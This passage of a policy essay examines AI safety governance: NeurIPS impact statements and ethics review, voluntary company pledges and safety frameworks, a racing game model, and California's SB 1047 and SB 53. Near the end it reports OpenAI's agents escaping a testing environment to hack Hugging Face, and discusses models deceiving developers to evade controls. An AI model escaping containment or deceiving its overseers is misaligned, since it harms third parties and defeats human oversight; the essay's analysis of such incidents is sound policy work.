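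Nobody has a reliable figure for how many statements named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym of "negative" in 80% of them and of "positive" in 90%. They call this a crude proxy. An author can describe a danger without using any of these synonyms, or use one in a technical sense.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents into themes. They did not count how many named harms either, but they show what authors chose to discuss:

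- 30% mentioned efficiency, often without explaining how it would affect society.
- 24% mentioned bias or fairness, and 19% privacy. These included papers that claimed to reduce the problem.
- 64% mentioned who might be affected, though sometimes only by naming a field such as healthcare.
- 21% suggested ways to use AI more safely or effectively.
- 9% indicated that the work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical.

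Some authors discussed only benefits, and others added one sentence about misuse at the end. They had little reason to do more, because the conference set no standard of quality. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Authors may also have avoided mentioning risks that would embarrass their employers. About 39% of the accepted papers had at least one author from industry.

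The requirement did get people to write about subjects they usually left out. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found that authors almost never discussed harms to society. But most authors seem to have written their statements after finishing the research, partly because the conference announced the rule late. By then, a statement could change how they described a project but was unlikely to affect whether they did it. Nanayakkara and colleagues did their study too early to tell whether anyone chose a different project the next year.

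### The checklist and ethics review

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. One question asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. The chairs said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which made it easier to fit in but harder to study. The discussion also counted toward the page limit, although the conference allowed an extra page.

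The conference expanded ethics review at the same time. In 2021 ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (about 3%) for ethics review, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues. The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive". They accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, all of which the authors met, and rejected one from the main track.

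Reviewers were inconsistent about what to flag. Two committees assessed the same 882 papers, and one flagged 23 while the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists, though chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one. When two ethics specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue. The chairs later searched for keywords and found papers that everyone had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

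The process kept growing. NeurIPS reported that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers in 2022. Chen, Mackey and Poland's *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* reports 396 volunteer ethics reviewers, up from 105 two years earlier. The basic design has changed little since 2024.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires authors to complete the checklist, but answering "no" to some of its questions is typically not a reason for rejection. Reviewers can flag a paper that may violate the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can reply. The ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can, however good the science is. The call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) says the process is not "disciplinary or punitive", but the handbook allows the conference to withdraw a published paper or inform an author's employer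 after a violation.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for leading conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. Since EMNLP 2025, these conferences have published each accepted paper's completed checklist, a change announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). A misleading answer can get a paper rejected before review, and publication adds some pressure to answer honestly because any reader can check the answers.

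### Who the norms reach

These norms changed what researchers wrote and, for a while, what some of them released. Following them usually took only an hour or two per paper, and some authors improved their work after ethics review. OpenAI's decision also created some demand for research on detecting machine-written text. There is no good evidence that the norms stopped a dangerous line of research. Their sanctions were weak, and reviewers saw most work only after it was finished.

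Conference requirements also depend on researchers wanting to publish at the conference. The longest NeurIPS impact statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. In 2023, OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 itself, without giving the model's size or training method, so NeurIPS had no paper to review and could not withhold acceptance.

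Companies that sell models depend more on customers than on conference papers. As the leading companies publish less about their best systems, conference rules increasingly apply to people working on less powerful ones, including academic safety researchers. Under the NeurIPS code, anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. This is reasonable when early publication would help attackers, but it gives a company some influence over when its critics publish. The company can release a model without submitting anything to NeurIPS, in which case only its own safety framework or the law restrains it.

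## Company pledges from 2023 to early 2026

In 2023 governments asked the companies that built the most capable AI models to make voluntary public commitments. If a few leading laboratories kept these commitments, they could raise safety standards together without licensing or inspections, and quickly change any terms that worked badly.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, four months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

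Much of the text concerns safety research. The companies promised to involve independent experts in red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, publish safety test results, and work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. They said they would advance research on how models reach decisions and on making them harder to misuse, but did not say how much they would spend.

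The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind its rivals could keep releasing new models that these promises didn't cover. For companies that signed in September, the White House widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that the companies had accepted some third-party oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them accountable. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

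One commitment was to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, the same month, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members can warn one another about new ways to bypass a model's safeguards, within the limits of antitrust law, and it publishes technical reports on managing risk. In October 2023, the forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, roughly the amount Musk had pledged in 2015. Outside researchers can apply for the money and read the reports, but they don't have access to the information members share in confidence. The forum is also poorly suited to policing its members, because they run it.

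In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Mistral from France, Zhipu.ai from China and Samsung, made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Before the next summit, in France, each company would also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

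The companies chose their own thresholds, though they said they would take advice from trusted bodies, including governments where appropriate. They promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public took part in assessing their risks. A company could keep that promise by stating that outsiders took no part. It could also withhold commercially sensitive details.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute this access.

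### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Bengio and colleagues describe the central device as an "if-then commitment", which requires the company to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and add safeguards to block dangerous requests before releasing it.

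Such a policy can create demand for safety research inside a company, because the company cannot launch a product until it has built and tested the required safeguards. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. The company switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but it links the policy to specific research needed for a product launch, and most of the commitments have no comparable evidence behind them.

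### How far companies complied

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

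The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Average scores were lower for commitments with little evidence.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
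| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

The top score is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The bottom score is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 17%. The two averages differ because the lower one gives Palantir zero on security and the higher one gives it full marks. Security was the weakest area either way, although a company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its models.

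Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, but the promise was so vague that almost any constructive step counted. Only eight had published evidence of testing by outside experts. Eight scored nothing for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since a company that wants people to claim a reward would want to advertise it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

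The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. This doesn't show that joining the forum made them behave better. They were mostly large companies with leading models of their own, and membership largely earned them one of the 30 points.

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could do the work and still score zero. A score of 53% therefore does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. The study also does not show what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 got the point for describing what their models can do, which a company selling a model will usually do anyway. For later agreements, the most important finding is that nobody had arranged to check whether the 16 companies kept their public promises to the White House.

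### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 companies' written policies with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall by adopting each other's practices.

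Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when writing about serious steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against what competitors were doing, which would allow them all to lower their standards together. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. They also compared a young industry with some that have had decades to learn from accidents.

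The newest independent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C-, xAI D, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025, but still had none more than a year after that deadline. The reviewers were also still urging Mistral, another Seoul signatory, to publish a full framework.

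One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It belongs to a different category, so it should not directly affect the framework grades. Readers can also easily check the detailed criticisms against the companies' documents. For example, the reviewers object that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' consent.

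Companies also keep changing the frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions and found that 75% of the substantive changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their accounts of the revisions, companies failed to identify 64% of the substantive changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of improvements. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But repeated runs mostly agreed, and Zhu's corrections lowered the strict figure.

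### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the most demanding safeguards are in the second group.

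Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it found its capability thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Second, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Third, a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

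The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

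Anthropic replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals that it grades itself on but does not commit to meeting. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required such a review when the policy came out.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of deceit, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people had thought.

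The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported the finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, criticizes voluntary commitments more generally because companies can revise them on their own, and when one company relaxes its standards, the others have a reason to follow. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures and strained on the other two.

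The first of Anthropic's reasons is the least persuasive. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has a greater need for a rule about what to do in the meantime, and Anthropic had used the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third reason is much better. A company that promises something it cannot do alone will eventually have to stop, break the promise or redefine it until it is easy to keep, and Anthropic said openly that it had considered and rejected redefining it. Anthropic also disclosed the change properly, by publishing a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. It has done the same for every revision since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four of these by 8 July.

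The new policy probably gives outsiders slightly more access to information for safety research but weakens Anthropic's incentive to fund such research. Outsiders get regular reports, and a few reviewers whom Anthropic appoints will see nearly everything in them. But a rule against launching until a safeguard works puts far more pressure on managers to fund it than a public goal does, since they can miss the goal and launch anyway.

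### When a pledge holds

A simple example with invented numbers tests Musk's 2017 argument that a company that takes care on its own falls behind its rivals. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Each can work carefully, at a cost of 10, or fast, at no cost. A fast laboratory always beats a careful one, but with probability p an accident destroys the prize. Careful laboratories have no accidents.

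If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 - 10 = 40. If only one is fast, it expects 100(1 - p), and its careful rival loses the 10 it spent. If both are fast, each expects 50(1 - p).

| Chance of an accident (p) | Both careful, each gets | Lone fast laboratory gets | Its careful rival gets | Both fast, each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 90 | -10 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 70 | -10 | 35 |
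| 0.7 | 40 | 30 | -10 | 15 |

When p is below 0.2, both laboratories prefer racing to being careful together. At 0.1, each gets 45 if both race and 40 if both are careful, so neither has a reason to ask for a pledge.

Between 0.2 and 0.6, both laboratories race even though both would be better off being careful. At 0.3, each gets 40 if both are careful and 35 if both race. But a laboratory gets 70 if it races while its rival is careful, and loses 10 if it is careful while its rival races. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each laboratory still does better by breaking it. A penalty of more than 30 would make it worthwhile to keep the promise as long as the rival did too. The penalty would have to exceed 45 to make care the better choice even against a rival that races.

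Above 0.6, a laboratory no longer gains by cheating if its rival is careful. At 0.7, it gets 40 by being careful and 30 by racing. Both laboratories will then keep their pledges without any penalty, but only if they believe each other, because a laboratory still does better to race if its rival is racing. At 0.7, it needs to be at least 71% sure that its rival will be careful. Outside inspection could provide that confidence even if the inspector could not punish anyone.

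Nobody knows p for a real AI model, and two companies may disagree about it. A company that estimates p at 0.1 will see no point in a pledge that a rival with an estimate of 0.7 considers essential. Safety research can therefore affect whether companies cooperate. Convincing evidence of a high accident risk would make pledges easier to keep, but Anthropic said its tests had failed to provide such evidence. Research that makes fast development safer would lower p and encourage racing, though with fewer accidents per race.

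So far the example has counted only the laboratories' own gains and losses. Suppose an accident also does 1,000 of damage to everyone else. At p = 0.1, racing is worth 90 to the two laboratories together but does expected damage of 100 to other people, for a total of -10. If both are careful, the total is 80. Care is better for society whenever p is above about 0.018, but the laboratories prefer racing until p reaches 0.2. Between those two values, pledges cannot help, because racing suits both laboratories and harms other people, so only someone outside the race has a reason to stop it. The example leaves out any gain to outsiders from having the prize sooner, which would weaken the case for care.

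### The models of Han and colleagues

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to analyse a more elaborate race. Each developer tends to copy strategies that have earned others more instead of calculating its best move, so successful strategies spread. The paper works out separately when safe behaviour would be best for the group and when it would spread. Where the two results differ, developers are in the same kind of trap as in the middle range of the example.

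Unlike the two-laboratory example, this model allows for more than two teams, for the chance that a developer that cuts corners is found out, and for disasters that hurt either the team that caused them or everyone in the race. When developers can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to come out ahead. But under some conditions taking the risk is better for the group, and under others safe behaviour spreads without help, so Han and colleagues do not conclude that governments should always punish developers who ignore safety.

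The same group's *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) starts from the problem that a regulator who punishes all risk-taking also stops risks worth taking. In the two-laboratory example with p = 0.1 and no harm to outsiders, a fine that forced both laboratories to be careful would reduce their combined gain from 90 to 80. The paper's alternative is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, with punishment for signatories who break it. In a short race, this gave good results in every scenario the researchers considered.

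In the model, other developers or an institution punish anyone who breaks the agreement, so somebody has to notice the breach and have the power to act on it. The result supports something closer to a contract that companies may decline to sign but are penalized for breaking. It does not support promises like those of 2023 and 2024, because the White House signatories faced no penalty and nobody was checking whether they complied.

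Both models also leave out most of the public. Han and colleagues judge outcomes by the average payoff across the population of developers, and even the collective disasters they model affect only the teams in the race. A developer that gains from racing while other people bear the risk would have no reason to sign the agreement, however well enforced.

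## California's frontier AI bills and the fear of harming research

Companies could not be fined for breaking the pledges they made to the White House or in Seoul. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made several of the same promises law in California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based. Opponents warned that it would badly damage university research and the free sharing of AI models. The bill prompted a more detailed public argument about whether a safety law would harm research than any earlier proposal had, and we can check many of the claims against its final text.

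### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on extra data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the law would cover a model slightly above that size. If the price of computing halved, the same model would cost about $69 million and the law would not cover it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. Falling computing prices would therefore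 have exempted more and more projects.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions if necessary. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

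The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computation cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. They would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though courts could also have awarded damages or ordered a company to change its behaviour.

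Legislators amended the bill at least nine times, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August. They made several changes in response to complaints from researchers and start-ups. They added the minimum costs for training and fine-tuning, and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. In August they removed a criminal penalty for false statements to the state and replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard courts already use in negligence cases.

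### Fears for universities

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in early August 2024 that the bill would harm start-ups, open-source development and universities. She expected developers to withhold their models if the law held them responsible for how other people used the models. She also argued that the shutdown requirement would make researchers hesitate to build on a model that somebody might turn off. Li had her own AI start-up by then, but she was also speaking for academics, who had far less computing power than companies.

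The bill had no general exemption for universities, but they would rarely have needed one. No university was close to spending $100 million on training a single model. A student could have fine-tuned an open model for $50,000, or tested how easily people could trick it, without having any obligations under the bill.

The bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. This applied only to clusters that could do 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 chips that each do 10^15, far more than any university had.

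The fear about shutdowns was mostly wrong too. A university running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it, because the model's developer no longer controlled that copy. Researchers using a model through the developer's servers could have lost access, but developers could already withdraw hosted models at any time.

### Fears for open models

Li's concern that companies would hold models back was much better founded. Academics and students at the University of California and other universities in the state raised the same concern in an open letter against the bill. They relied on models whose weights companies had published, and worried that the companies would stop publishing them.

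In their testing procedures, developers would have had to account for what people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company cannot recall published weights, so the duty to take reasonable care would have been harder to satisfy for an open model than for a hosted one, even though the same wording applied to both.

Some clauses would have limited the damage to research. A developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm caused by other software to which its model had not materially contributed. However, the definition of a modified copy was unclear about fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which includes nearly all academic fine-tuning. Lawyers might have advised a company to keep its weights private until a court settled the question.

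SB 1047 would have prevented developers from making a university take over their liability in return for access. This would have protected researchers who got access, but it would also have given cautious developers another reason not to provide it.

Few open models were at risk in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model it released that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Researchers could have lost access to later, larger models. This would have mattered to safety researchers who examine a model's internal workings, because they need the weights.

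Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who had led Google Brain, argued that safety depends on how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. The Stanford panel had preferred this approach in 2016, before general-purpose models made it harder to apply. In making this argument, Ng also did not identify a research project that SB 1047 would have stopped.

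CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, claimed more broadly that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI also opposed it. The largest companies would have borne most of the cost, while university researchers mainly risked losing access to models those companies might otherwise publish.

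### The supporters' case

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig urged California's leaders to pass the bill, which they considered light and minimal regulation. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it. They argued that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe dangers and add reasonable safeguards.

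The bill was light in that a developer needed no licence or other permission to train or release a model, wrote its own protocol and judged the risk itself. But calling it "minimal" understates the burden of annual audits, signed statements of compliance and possible damages. A company with a good safety framework would already have done much of the work, but under the bill it would have faced far more serious consequences for doing it badly.

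The employees were probably right that companies could do the bill's testing, since it required reasonable care, not proof that a model was safe. Anthropic later found that its biology tests could not determine how dangerous its models were. The company would not have broken the law just by getting an inconclusive result, but it would still have had to decide whether to release the model, and a court might later have judged that decision unreasonable.

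SB 1047 might also have increased demand for safety research. Developers would have needed better tests, and auditors would have needed people who understood them. Companies would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They would not have had to publish these records, so academics would have benefited from them only if a company chose to share them.

The strongest clauses for safety researchers protected whistleblowers. They would have barred a developer from punishing an employee for telling the attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. They also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, which would have included some of the outside experts whom companies bring in to test models.

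### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) worried about curtailing innovation but did not claim that the bill would harm universities or safety research.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only large and expensive models, which might give people a "false sense of security" because smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a risky setting or for something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

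The first objection is reasonable, but acting on it would make research harder. A law that covers small specialised models could easily apply to a university biology group or a safety non-profit, both of which SB 1047's cost threshold exempted. A regulator could look for dangerous capabilities instead of counting training operations, but someone would have to test many more models to find out which the law covered.

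Newsom asked for evidence, but SB 1047 would have produced evidence by requiring developers to test models, keep the results and report incidents. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. His argument is stronger against the bill's liability provisions and its ban on unreasonably risky releases than against the duties to test and report.

After the veto, he set up a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a new law. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

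### SB 53

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. An analysis for the California Legislature called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it was based on the expert group's recommendations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had objected to, but dropped the cost test. The heaviest duties now depend on a company's revenue.

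| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main safety rule | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt |
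| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first violation of SB 1047 could have brought a civil penalty of $100 million. A violation of SB 53 brings a penalty of at most $1 million, which is a small deterrent for a company with billions in revenue, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

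Under SB 53, the attorney general can enforce a company's safety framework, which was previously a voluntary promise. The company still writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that companies often failed to identify such changes, and this requirement should make them harder to hide. However, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking a demanding framework but not for writing a vague one.

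Published frameworks are useful to outside researchers. Stelling and colleagues point out that if every company's framework has the same gap, the safety methods needed to fill it may be underdeveloped, and researchers can work on those methods. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

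The law's requirements for research are fairly light. A university that fine-tunes an existing model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. A company can let outsiders evaluate an unreleased model without publishing the report that a public release would require. Researchers can also study deception without reporting every instance, because a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception has not caused a reportable deception incident.

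SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have. It will often cover a company's own safety researchers, since their job is to assess or manage serious risks. An outside tester or an engineer on another team may have to rely on weaker general protections.

Both bills included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that could help researchers who cannot afford enough computing power. SB 53 creates only a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, so it does not yet give university researchers any computing time. Even the consortium depends on funding from the legislature. It must report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves.

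### The first year of SB 53

There is no good evidence yet of what SB 53 has cost companies or how it has affected safety research, and no fine under it seems to have become public. State agencies must start producing summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, so accident researchers will have only anonymised totals, which are much less useful than detailed reports in a common format.

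The AI industry has not left California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (2026) cites a report that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This investment counts against the fear that any state safety law would drive companies away. It is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed much greater liability, and we can infer little from it about university researchers.

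SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. The law defines most critical incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and nobody reported any of these. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The San Francisco news site Mission Local said in a headline that the law "didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks", and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the article.

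SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone died. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway, so the difference matters more for a future company that would prefer to stay quiet.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, investigated OpenAI and sued it on 16 November 2026. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about safety, but it does not mention SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had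 already strengthened its safeguards.

The case shows that existing law can apply to research inside a company even when a special AI law may not. Existing law can also be less predictable, because a developer cannot easily know in advance which experiment a judge will call a public nuisance, whereas SB 53 specifies when a report is due. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could halt all work on those models, including safety research.

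OpenAI now supports a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. This would regulate some safety research directly, since companies run these evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous. Monitoring would make the research more expensive, but there is little case for exempting a test that lets a model attack third parties.

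Newsom has also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The idea of a kill switch caused much of the opposition in 2024, when SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut down models under their control before they began training them.

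### Private auditors under public supervision

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about outside assessment of AI systems. Under one of them, SB 813, California will set standards for private organisations that assess AI risks but will not require anyone to hire them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify and when they should lose their status. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies, universities and non-profits can apply. Approved organisations will have to describe their methods in annual reports.

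An approved assessor can charge the company it assesses a normal market fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Assessors still have an incentive to be lenient, because a company that dislikes one assessor's conclusions can hire another the next year. The agency can set rules on conflicts of interest and withdraw an assessor's status, but it will need enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad assessment.

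A company may want an assessment because an audit under the state's standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, although it does not settle the case. Scherer's 2016 proposal offered a much bigger reward, since certified companies would have faced lighter liability. California's version will probably attract fewer companies, but it does less damage if an assessor approves a dangerous model.

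An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law gives the work to an existing agency instead.

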